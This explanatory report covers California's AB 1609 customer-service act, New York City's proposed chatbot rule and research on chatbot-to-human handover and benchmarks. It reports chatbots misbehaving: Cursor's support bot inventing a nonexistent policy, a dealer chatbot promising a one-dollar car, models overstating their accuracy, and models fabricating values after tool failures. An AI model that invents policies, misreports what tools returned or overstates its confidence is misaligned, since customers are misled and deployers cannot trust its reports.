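The United States, like the EU, has no general right to human customer service. California has created one for customers of very large companies, effective 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 28 September 2026, promising "Less time running in circles with customer service chatbots" (Newsroom America, *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). Three weeks later, New York City proposed its own rule. California's act mostly regulates how long a customer waits for a person, while the city's rule would also cover how the chatbot treats the customer in the meantime.

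### What large companies must do from January

GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The act applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. An early version covered only businesses that offered a chatbot, but lawmakers dropped that condition. A large retailer with a telephone menu and no chatbot must therefore comply, even though the act's chapter heading is "Customer Service Chatbots".

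A company may not represent that its chatbot is human. It must also disclose clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Unlike California's older bot law, this duty applies even if the business does not mean to deceive anyone, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The older law might well not have covered "Sophie", the refund chatbot with a woman's photograph, but a large Californian shop would now have to disclose that Sophie is artificial. A scripted menu with the same name could still fall outside the act, because the act defines a chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses".

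During regular business hours, the company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform it uses for customer service. Recognising "commonly understood commands" is enough, so a chatbot that responds when someone types "agent" complies without displaying a button, and a customer who doesn't think to ask may never find out that she can. In June 2026 the bill still required this option to be "clear and conspicuous", but the final text requires only a "simple" one.

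Once a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect her to an employee within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. The company seems free to choose, so it could comply without ever connecting anyone within 15 minutes. Pharmacies may instead return her call within one business hour.

After the customer reaches an employee, the company must try not to keep her waiting more than 15 minutes at a time or more than an hour in total. The hour includes time spent waiting for someone more senior.

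The act is less clear about opening hours. It defines regular business hours as those in which a company "customarily maintains customer-service functions", and adds that they include ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven days. Lawmakers probably meant these figures as minimums, but a company whose staff answer for six hours a day could argue that those customary hours are its regular business hours.

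The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests sent by email, web form or voicemail. A company that has no telephone line on 1 January 2027 does not have to open one, as long as customers can promptly reach an employee in another way. In June the cut-off date for this exemption was 1 January 2026. Lawmakers have since delayed it by a year, so a company could close its telephone line in December 2026 and still qualify.

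### From five minutes to one business day

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democrat from Hollywood, introduced the bill in January 2026. In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea and campaigns for it. *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026) names the sponsor as District 9 of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union whose members include call-centre workers.

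The January version only stated what lawmakers intended to do, but it already included a five-minute limit. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) has the text of each later version, and the main changes were these:

| | 19 March | 14 April | 10 June | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment normally within an hour | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
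| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Must the company estimate the wait? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000, only for a pattern or practice | $10,000 | $5,000, then $10,000 | $5,000, then $10,000 |
| Attorney General can make regulations | Yes | Yes | No | No |

From April onwards, companies had only to make a good-faith effort to meet the time limits. The April version also let the customer choose whether to talk to someone as soon as possible or make an appointment, and whether to use text, email or telephone. In the last version, the company made both choices.

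Most of the changes made the bill less burdensome for companies. But lawmakers also extended it to large businesses that have no chatbot and removed the requirement that prosecutors show a pattern of violations before a court can fine a company. The Senate passed the bill on 30 August by 29 votes to 9, and the Assembly gave its final approval the next day by 58 to 18.

GovBuddy's summary of the act still mentions regulations by the Attorney General, but the enacted text doesn't give the Attorney General power to issue them. The act leaves several important terms undefined, and without regulations to define them, companies will have to wait for a court to do so.

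### The union's case and the opponents' case

The CWA argued that chatbots trap people in repetitive loops and scripted answers, and that failing to get help can put their health, jobs and basic needs at risk. It also argued that chatbots threaten its members' jobs. The union has an interest in laws that require companies to employ people, but its description of the loops matches what bank customers told the CFPB in 2023.

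The act may do less for jobs than the union hopes. An agent can be an employee, a contractor or any other representative of the company. The act does not require agents to be in California or even in the United States, so a company could meet the 15-minute limit by hiring a call centre in Manila.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis prepared for a hearing in June, sided with customers and said of chatbots that "everybody hates them". It cited a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Of that group, 16%, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, said they would wait 11 minutes or longer. By that measure, a 15-minute limit is longer than most customers would wait.

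Business groups opposed the bill throughout. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote to the Assembly in April on behalf of 11 organisations, including insurers, debt collectors and technology companies. It called the five- and ten-minute limits "nonstarters" and warned that employees would rush and make mistakes. Its best example was a caller who says an account holder has died and asks to transfer the pension. The company has to confirm the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and a hurried employee might approve a fraudster's request.

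The limits apply only to waiting, so they don't force an employee to end a conversation. But time the caller spends on hold while the employee consults a specialist counts toward the hour. The objection was therefore strong against a ten-minute total but is much weaker against an hour, especially since difficult cases usually need documents and a second call.

By June the coalition had grown to 19 organisations, even though the bill had become milder. CalChamber sent a long list of requests that month, and lawmakers granted several. The final act defines a customer's residence by account address, so a company does not have to work out where each caller is. It also excuses companies during power cuts and telecommunications outages. The companies had asked for 48 hours to arrange an appointment, but the act gives them one business day.

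Lawmakers refused the coalition's request that the duty apply only if the chatbot had been unable to deal with the customer's concern. That condition would have badly weakened the act by letting companies judge whether their own chatbots had failed. As enacted, the act allows a chatbot to answer first, but the duty applies whenever the customer asks for a person. Lawmakers also declined to give companies notice and a chance to correct a violation before they are fined.

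The Business Software Alliance still objected, in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), a letter sent five days after the last amendment, that the bill reached services sold to other businesses. The act now exempts communication lines meant solely for dealings between businesses and defines a customer as a natural person, which seems to meet most of this objection. A software company that serves both small firms and individuals through the same chat window may still have to determine whether each user is asking as a business or as an individual.

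The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, addressed the March version of the bill in its testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It argued that companies use chatbots partly to cope with sudden rises in demand, and that a five-minute limit would force them to employ more people instead.

The appointment option largely addresses this point. Suppose a company receives 2,000 requests for a person in a ten-hour day, 600 of them in the busiest hour, and each conversation takes ten minutes. To connect everyone in that hour within 15 minutes, it would need about 80 to 100 employees. If appointments spread the conversations evenly over the day, it would need about 34. The company saves money, but a customer with an urgent problem may have to wait until the next day.

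Reason Foundation's other criticism was that the bill did not require companies to record or report how long customers waited, so the Attorney General would have had to rely on complaints. This applies even more strongly to the final act, which omits both the "tracking mechanisms" proposed in the January version and the complaints process that the March version required companies to have.

The think tank suggested judging companies by whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or a machine. This is attractive in principle, since most people want a refund rather than a conversation. But if the company decides what counts as resolved, it may include customers who gave up, as the containment rate does.

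### Good faith and "commercially reasonable" standards

The act contains a safe harbour, a provision that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A company has made a good-faith effort if its standards are "commercially reasonable and practicable" and it designed them with the aim of obeying the act. CalChamber wanted the second condition removed because it invites disputes about what a company intended, but lawmakers kept it.

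That condition separates deliberate understaffing from unexpected demand. A retailer might decide that its cheapest option is a level of staffing that regularly leaves customers waiting 40 minutes on Mondays. It might call this commercially reasonable, since many competitors may do the same, but it could hardly claim to have designed its staffing to meet a 15-minute limit. A retailer that planned for a normal January and then had to recall a popular heater would have a good defence even if waits reached two hours.

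The harder cases lie between these two. A company might set itself a 15-minute target, hire enough people to meet it four days out of five, and argue that meeting it on the fifth would cost too much. Spain's law sets a percentage for its three-minute limit, but the act sets none, so a judge would have to decide whether 80% is enough. The judge would probably look at what other large companies do, which would let those companies set their own standard. Goldman saw the same problem in measuring OpenAI against industry practice.

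The safe harbour covers only the duties that require a good-faith effort. A company that passes its chatbot off as a human, or provides no way to ask for a person, cannot use it.

### Who is left out

The act exempts hospitals when they communicate about care or billing. It also exempts telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own rules, and consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit reports. Federal law already requires the nationwide agencies to provide a free telephone number with staff available during normal business hours, though it sets no limit on the wait. These companies would otherwise seem to have the weakest case for an exemption because, as the CFPB noted, nobody chooses them.

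The act also excludes free services, so it gives a person locked out of a free social media account no right to reach an employee, however large the company. Paying subscribers' rights are less certain. The act excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option", and a company with both free and paid versions could argue that this excludes the whole service. But the phrase "parts of services" suggests that lawmakers meant to exclude only the free version.

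CalChamber asked lawmakers to exclude prospective customers, but they refused, and the definition of a customer service agent still mentions service to "prospective and existing customers". But under an amendment intended to settle a different question, the act now determines residence by a customer's account address. Someone who is only asking about a fare may have no account, so a Californian in Moffatt's position might fall outside the act.

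Public agencies are not private businesses, so the act would not have helped anyone misled by a chatbot like New York's MyCity.

### A person who may not be able to help

In its June letter, CalChamber asked whether a company complies when it connects the customer to any employee, or only to one who can deal with the customer's problem, such as a fraud specialist. The final act does not directly resolve this. It requires a connection to a "customer service agent", which it defines as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the company. It does not mention training, access to the customer's records or authority to make a refund.

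Under this wording, an employee who can only read out the policy the chatbot already quoted seems to be enough. Zbur's statement in support of the bill described a human who could understand people's situation "and help solve the problem", but the act contains none of that language.

The limits on waiting after a customer reaches an employee provide a little more protection. If the employee has to transfer the customer to a specialist, the company must try to keep each extra wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. But these limits help only if a specialist exists and the employee agrees to the transfer. Unlike Spain, California doesn't give customers the right to insist on speaking to a supervisor.

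The act also doesn't require the chatbot's answers to be accurate. A company could meet the two-minute limit for connecting customers to a person while its chatbot misstates the warranty to everyone who doesn't ask for one. Those customers must rely on other laws, including AB 316, which bars a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy for the harm. The act expressly preserves claims under those laws.

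### Who can enforce the act

Only a public prosecutor, such as the Attorney General, can bring an action under the act itself. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but the act does not define a violation. A company that ignored 1,000 requests in a month could owe up to $9,995,000 if each request counted as a violation, or at most $5,000 if the whole month counted as one. CalChamber asked lawmakers to rule out penalties for each customer or call. They didn't, which slightly favours counting each request separately.

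The act's effect depends largely on whether anyone brings a case. The Senate's appropriations committee estimated that the act would cost the state's Department of Justice at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year if the department enforced it, and nothing otherwise, though the act provides no money.

Customers may be able to sue indirectly, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that break other statutes. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim based on a federal banking statute under which customers could no longer sue directly. AB 1609 "does not establish a private right of action", but it does not expressly forbid claims under other laws. A customer who kept paying for a subscription because she could not reach anyone to cancel it might therefore have a case. She could recover the money the company took from her, but not damages for her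 lost time.

### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published its proposal on 20 October 2026. Under the rule, a business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it used an automated customer service system without clearly telling consumers at the start that they were not dealing with a human. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* notes that this covers telephone menus as well as AI chatbots. The rule is stricter than California's disclosure duty, which applies only when people are likely to be misled, and it would cover a scripted version of Sophie.

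New York City's proposed rule goes beyond disclosure. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that an automated system would have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". A business would break the rule if its system repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that did not address their question, or repeatedly gave them irrelevant or wrong answers. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes the aim as getting people to an employee quickly when a chatbot cannot fulfil their request.

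The rule would also create a rebuttable presumption. If a system offered no route to a person, the city could treat that as evidence of a violation, and the business would have to prove otherwise. This is less strict than an outright duty to employ people. A parking app whose automated system reliably corrected every mistaken charge might be able to rebut the presumption, but a bank whose system kept sending customers back through the same steps could not.

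Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration calls the proposal the first of its kind in the country. California had signed its act three weeks earlier, so the claim is true only of the city's approach of treating a doom loop as a form of deception. Businesses may dispute that a loop deceives anyone, since a chatbot can show the wrong menu without making a false statement. The city could reply that a business promises help when it labels a window "customer service", so the label is misleading if the system can't provide it.

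The ban on repeated wrong answers would change less than it appears to, because the city's consumer law already prohibits misleading statements, and one false answer about a price could violate it. The department evidently thinks that existing law covers chatbots. Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026) reports that the department has sued CarGurus, a car-comparison website, over alleged junk fees, false advertising and a misleading AI chatbot. The new rule would mainly help with answers that are useless but not false, such as a help page about deliveries shown three times to someone asking for a refund.

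It remains unclear whether "repeatedly" means, for example, giving one customer the same wrong answer five times or giving 5,000 customers one wrong answer each. The second case causes more harm, but no customer in it experiences a loop. Counting wrong answers across customers would give businesses a reason to check their transcripts for common errors.

*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public comment on the proposal from an anonymous New Yorker who had to shout at a pharmacy's AI telephone system for more than four minutes to leave a message that the staff had asked for. The commenter did not need to speak to a person and would have been content with voicemail. A rule about timely help could cover this complaint, while a rule that only guaranteed access to a person would also solve it but cost more than voicemail.

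The comment period was due to end in December 2026, and the city does not appear to have adopted the rule by early that month. The same department's proposed rule on cancelling subscriptions was published on 8 April 2026 (National Law Review, 2026) and took effect on 1 October (City of New York, *Click to Cancel*). If the chatbot rule took as long, it would apply from about the middle of April 2027, though the city could still change it before then.

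The department seems likely to enforce any rule it adopts. It has gained money and staff, and its commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to businesses from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement.

Legal 500's *New York City's Proposed POWER Act* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would let people sue businesses for unfair, abusive or unlawful practices in the city. If the city adopted both measures, people harmed by a business's chatbot might be able to sue instead of waiting for Levine's department to act. At present they would probably have to use the state's deceptive practices law, which lets a successful claimant recover the greater of her actual loss and $50.

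### One broken refrigerator under both sets of rules

Suppose a woman in Fresno buys a refrigerator for $1,100 from a national retailer with $3 billion in revenue, and it stops cooling three weeks later. On Friday, 15 January 2027, she opens the retailer's chat and explains the problem three times. Each time, the chatbot shows her the delivery-tracking page. At 4 p.m. she types "human" to ask for a person.

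Under California's act, the retailer can comply by offering her an appointment. Its staff work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, and the following Monday is a federal holiday, so one business day from her request runs until 4 p.m. on Tuesday, by which time her food has spoiled. The retailer has probably met the act's requirements even if the employee who calls just reads her the returns policy and suggests that she contact the manufacturer.

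The three wrong pages don't matter under the act, because its time limits start only when the customer asks for a person. If the retailer had left her in a queue for 50 minutes without offering an appointment, it would have missed the limit. She could complain to the Attorney General, who would have to consider whether the retailer's staffing standards were commercially reasonable. Any penalty would go to public funds, not to her.

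Suppose she lives in Queens and New York City has adopted its rule as proposed. The chatbot must identify itself as automated before she starts typing. It has shown her the delivery page three times, and that page is irrelevant because her refrigerator has already arrived. She can therefore argue that the retailer has committed a deceptive practice before she asks for a person. Tuesday's appointment might also not count as timely help, since a broken refrigerator is urgent.

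But the city's standard is harder to apply than California's, because an official would have to read the conversation and judge it rather than check whether 15 minutes have passed. The retailer could argue that three attempts are reasonable, or that the customer described the problem badly. It would also point out that she did get an appointment, so the presumption against systems with no route to a person would not apply.

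The difference would be greater if the chatbot had told her that the warranty had expired when it had 11 months left. California's act would not apply to that statement. New York City could pursue it as a misleading statement, and also under the new rule if the chatbot kept repeating it. In either place, she could also sue the retailer for a loss that the false answer caused, though she would face the usual difficulty of proving carelessness.

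### Bills in Congress and in other states

Congress has considered a national right to reach a person, but as a way to keep call-centre work in the United States. In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would require customer service agents to disclose immediately where they are or that they are AI, and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request. It would also penalise companies that move call-centre work abroad, for example by making them ineligible for new federal grants and loans.

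The CWA supports this bill too, and it protects the union's members much better than California's act does, because it would require the employee who answers to be in the United States. Customers gain less from that requirement, since an employee in Manila who can order a replacement for a broken refrigerator is more useful than one in Ohio who can't. Requiring American staff would also make each conversation more expensive, which gives companies another reason to make it difficult to ask for a person. In June 2026 the committee said federal efforts had so far been unsuccessful.

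State laws have mostly required only disclosure. Maine requires a business to tell consumers about a chatbot if they might otherwise take it for a human. Utah's general rule requires disclosure only when a customer clearly asks whether she is talking to a machine. Neither state gives customers a right to reach a person. In 2025, California considered a broader disclosure bill, AB 410, which would have required bots to identify themselves before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked. It did not get past the Senate's appropriations committee.

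Businesses complain that rules like these are becoming a patchwork. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, opposed a separate group of AI bills before the New York City Council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Tomkowitz argued that the bills' broad definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could cover routine customer service tools, and that small businesses struggle with differing state rules.

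The complaint is weaker for customer service than for some other subjects. California's act and the city's proposal do not contradict each other, and a company that announces its chatbot at the start of every conversation and connects customers to a person within a few minutes would come close to satisfying both. California's act exempts small businesses. A large company's main cost is staff, which it would also have to pay for under a single national rule.

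### Could federal law override these rules?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state and local law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to replace them with a national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute appears to have overridden state AI laws in general.

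AB 1609 would be harder to override than its chapter heading suggests. A law that pre-empted state regulation of AI would probably remove its disclosure rules, which apply only to AI. But its duty to connect people to an employee applies to every large business, including those that don't use AI. The ban the House passed in 2025 would have spared some requirements that general laws impose equally on AI and other systems, and California could argue that its time limits are customer service requirements of that kind. New York City could make a similar argument about its proposal, which also covers traditional telephone menus.

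Older federal statutes may be a more immediate threat, at least in two industries that feature in many chatbot disputes. Since 1978 federal law has barred states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In 2008 the federal appeals court for New York used this ban to strike down a state law requiring airlines to provide water, food and working toilets during long delays on the ground. If those amenities count as airline services, telephone support probably does too, so airlines would have a strong argument against the city's rule.

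Airlines would have a weaker preemption argument in California. The federal appeals court there reads "service" in the Airline Deregulation Act more narrowly than the one covering New York. In 2016 it held that the word did not cover airport check-in kiosks, although it rejected the claim in that case for another reason. A passenger in Los Angeles who has been given the wrong bereavement rule may therefore have a right to reach the airline's staff, while a passenger in New York would not.

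National banks have a similar defence against state consumer laws that significantly interfere with their federal powers. California's bankers' association opposed AB 1609, so a bank might well raise this defence. It would have to show that having to return a call by the next business day significantly interferes with those powers.

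## How a chatbot decides to pass a customer to a person, and how well it does

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, noticed that switching computers logged them out. One of them asked customer support why, and a chatbot named "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Fisher (2025) reports in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* that no such policy existed.

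The customer posted the answer on Reddit, where others called the rule "asinine" and said they were cancelling their subscriptions. One wrote that they ran ten machines and did not want ten subscriptions. The company corrected the answer three hours later, when the story was already spreading. Sharon Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Truell later said that Cursor had begun labelling AI replies to support emails.

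Labelling a chatbot's replies makes customers more careful, but the replies can still contain invented rules. Cursor was still looking for the cause of the problem, so its chatbot had no true explanation to give and should have passed the question to an employee. Cursor's customers were software developers who compared their experiences in public within hours. A bank's customers rarely do that, so a similar invented rule could go unnoticed for months.

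### What triggers a handover

The simplest trigger is a customer asking for a person. The software either looks for words such as "agent" or uses a language model to recognise less obvious requests, such as "is anybody there?" According to Brinsa, New York City's proposed rule describes a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait.

Deployers can also write fixed rules that send certain topics, such as stolen cards or deaths, to staff even when the chatbot might be able to handle them. These rules don't rely on the model's estimate of its own ability, but the chatbot still has to detect the topic, and a keyword list could easily miss a message like "Someone took $300 out of my account".

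A chatbot may also transfer a customer when a request exceeds what it is allowed to authorise. A chatbot acts through tools, which are functions the deployer lets it use, such as looking up a booking. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated airline whose chatbot has tools to book, change and cancel reservations, and to transfer the customer to a human. A real airline might let its chatbot refund up to £100 and require an employee for anything larger. It should build that limit into the refund software, so that a customer can't get a larger refund by persuading the chatbot. The chatbot could still promise a larger refund, just as the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for a dollar.

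The chatbot can also pass the customer to a person when confidence in its answer is low or when the customer seems frustrated. Both triggers are harder to get right than a fixed rule.

The employee who takes over needs the transcript, any identity checks the customer has passed, and a record of what the chatbot looked up, did and promised. Many deployers would also like a summary, which saves reading time but can repeat the chatbot's mistakes. If Cursor's chatbot had summarised the case as "customer objects to one-device policy", a new employee might have defended the policy. The request also has to reach the right team, because a general queue is little help to someone reporting a theft.

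### How unsure is too unsure?

Suppose a wrong answer from a bank's chatbot costs $25 on average, including the customer's loss, and a handover costs $5 in staff time. If the chatbot has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $25. The two options cost the same when *p* is 80%, so the chatbot should answer above that level and hand over below it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the general formula:

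threshold = 1 − (cost of a handover ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

The formula assumes that the employee always gets the answer right and that the chatbot's estimate of *p* is accurate.

Suppose 1,000 customers each ask a question. The chatbot estimates a 98% chance that its answer is right for 600 of them, 90% for 200, 70% for 120 and 40% for 80, and these estimates are accurate. A handover is unnecessary if the chatbot would have answered correctly.

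| Hand over if less sure than | Handovers | Unnecessary handovers | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 | 116 | $2,900 |
| 50% | 80 | 32 | 68 | $2,100 |
| 80% | 200 | 116 | 32 | $1,800 |
| 95% | 400 | 296 | 12 | $2,300 |

The 80% threshold is cheapest even though more than half of its handovers are unnecessary. If a wrong answer cost $100, as it might when a customer is reporting a theft, the 95% threshold would be cheapest. A bank should therefore set different thresholds for questions about stolen cards and branch opening hours. The cheapest policy also depends on whose losses the bank counts. If it ignores the customer's loss and puts the cost of a wrong answer at $6, never handing over becomes cheapest.

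An overconfident chatbot answers questions it should pass to a person. If it overstates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points, it puts that chance at 85% for questions where it is really 70%. The threshold is still 80%, so the chatbot answers those questions itself, and the number of wrong answers rises from 32 to 68.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or a hotel guest had cancelled. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. To separate a model's caution from its confidence in its prediction, the researchers usually told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. Some models tended to act when that accuracy was only about 54%, while others still tended to hand the case over at 90%. Larger models were not consistently more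 or less cautious.

Without the accuracy figure, most models overestimated their own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The researchers inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models handed cases over. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%.

Some of this is fixable. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as a handover and let it reason for longer, it made the right choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. Extra training brought a small Qwen model close to 100% when the prompt included the accuracy figure, but only to about 84% when it didn't. A customer service chatbot gets no such figure unless the deployer tracks how often its answers on each topic are right. The tested models are now well behind the best, and none of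 the tasks was a customer service conversation, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots. The results do show that a deployer can't assume a new model will hand over as often as the old one did.

### Frustrated customers at Alibaba

Waiting for a customer to become frustrated seems to be a poor way to decide when to hand a chat to a person. The best evidence comes from an August 2024 experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled routine chats, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves.

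Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker if the problem was beyond the AI or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. Of the 11,069 chats that the AI started, 65% ended up with a person. The researchers compared each one with a similar chat that a worker had handled from the beginning:

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
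|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the problem was beyond the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The software usually detected frustration late in the conversation. Workers who took over at that stage replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation and stopped trying.

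That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than random assignment suggests. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but it did not randomize the reasons for handing over chats. The researchers matched chats on features such as the type of problem and the customer's history, but an angry customer's chat may still have been matched with a calm customer's. Pay may have mattered too. Alibaba paid a quality bonus for the harder chats that only people handled, but apparently paid for routine chats by number alone, so a worker lost little by giving an angry customer minimal effort.

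A deployer can avoid much of the problem by using signs that appear before anger. A customer who asks the same question or rejects the same help page twice probably needs a person, even if she is still polite.

### What the containment rate leaves out

Suppose 100 people use a shop's chatbot and 70 of them never reach an employee. Fifty of the 70 got what they needed, 12 gave up and 8 left believing something false. The containment rate, which is the share of users who never reach an employee, is 70%, although the chatbot helped only half of its users. If the shop makes the chatbot ignore the word "agent" and ten more people give up, the rate rises to 80%.

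A better measure, as with Klarna's figures, is repeat contact. This is the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set period, which was seven days at Alibaba. At Alibaba, 43% of all chats led to another contact, and people handled most of those chats, so a chatbot's figure means little without one for staff. The chats that Alibaba's AI finished alone led to repeat contact about as often as comparable human chats, but customers rated them almost a point lower. The AI probably solved problems about as often as people did, but in a way customers disliked. From ratings alone, Alibaba might have concluded that the AI was failing to solve them.

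Counting repeat contacts misses people who give up and, unless the company links its phone and chat records, people who telephone instead. A company can also ask customers whether their problem is solved and count only those who say yes, but few people reply. At Alibaba, customers rated only 17% of chats. Customers may also say yes before they discover a mistake, as Jake Moffatt would have after the Air Canada chat. For a refund, the company can check its own records to see whether it sent the money.

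Only an audit of transcripts is likely to find the eight customers who left believing something false. The auditor needs the conversation, the correct policy and a log of what the software actually did. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) lists questions for an AI to answer about each conversation, including "Did the agent claim an action it did not perform?" It also has a separate outcome for customers whom the chatbot "appropriately transferred". Those transfers would count as failures under a containment target. An AI auditor also makes mistakes, so staff should check a sample of its verdicts.

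### Benchmarks for customer service chatbots

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. The best-known one for customer service is τ-bench, published in 2024 by Sierra, a company that sells customer service AI. A language model plays a customer with an identity, a history and preferences (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). The chatbot must handle her request using a set of tools and the company's policies. A 2025 version, τ²-bench, added phone faults that the customer has to help fix on her own device. Some tasks require the chatbot to act, and others require it to refuse (*PolicyGuide*, 2026).

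The scoring makes the benchmark a weak test of handover. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, explains that the chatbot passes if the reservations database ends up in the right state and the customer has been told certain required facts. An AI judge also assesses whether the chatbot followed the policy, but its assessment does not affect the result. A chatbot could therefore correctly refuse a refund, invent a reason for the refusal, and still pass.

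GPT-5.1 ranked first on the airline tasks in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results on 20 November 2026, with 80.0%. OpenRouter routes requests between AI models and runs the test to compare the companies that host the models, so its ranking does not show which models are strongest. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the airline, retail and telecoms tasks.

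The remaining failures are hard to interpret because some tasks are faulty. Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. It drops, for example, tasks whose answer key requires the chatbot to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version published in October, reports that invalid tasks remain despite revisions.

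*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, set at a fictional bank with 698 documents. In one of its 97 tasks, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the chatbot to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require it to cancel the card instead. The average task requires information from about 19 documents. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks. Even when the researchers gave models the right documents, the best score was 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Sometimes a chatbot accepted a customer's claim that the bank had approved her dispute, though the bank's records showed it was still under review.

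Those scores are out of date. In Sierra's later update, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks, and it succeeded on all four attempts at 20.6% of tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher. The tasks are deliberately complicated, and a chatbot fails a task if it gets one step out of ten wrong, so a low score doesn't mean that most bank customers get wrong answers.

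Sierra also noticed that when customers were frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents again for the right procedure for passing them to staff, while weaker models stuck to their original plan. Sierra gives no figures for this and has an interest in showing that chatbots are improving. But if Sierra is right, a deployer can improve handovers by putting a clear procedure where the model can find it.

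*CXBench* (October 2026) fixes part of the scoring problem by assessing the process separately from the outcome. A chatbot that processes a return without the customer's confirmation can lose marks even if the outcome is right. Benchmarks would need the same separation to measure whether a chatbot is honest about why it is passing a customer to a person.

### Missing answers and invented obstacles

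Only two of the 97 τ-Knowledge tasks test whether the chatbot makes up information that is missing from the bank's documents. When the researchers removed all the documents, models completed about 2% of tasks on average, roughly what they would score by passing those two and failing the rest. This is mildly encouraging, but detecting that every document is missing is easier than detecting one gap in 700 documents, which is closer to what Cursor's chatbot had to do.

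A chatbot's tools can also fail in the middle of a conversation. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that models sometimes respond by stating values the tools never returned instead of reporting the failure. For example, a bank's chatbot that can't retrieve a customer's account might make up a balance. The paper points out that older benchmarks gave an invented value and an honest report of failure the same score, because neither was the correct answer. Developers aiming for high scores therefore had no reason to prefer the honest report.

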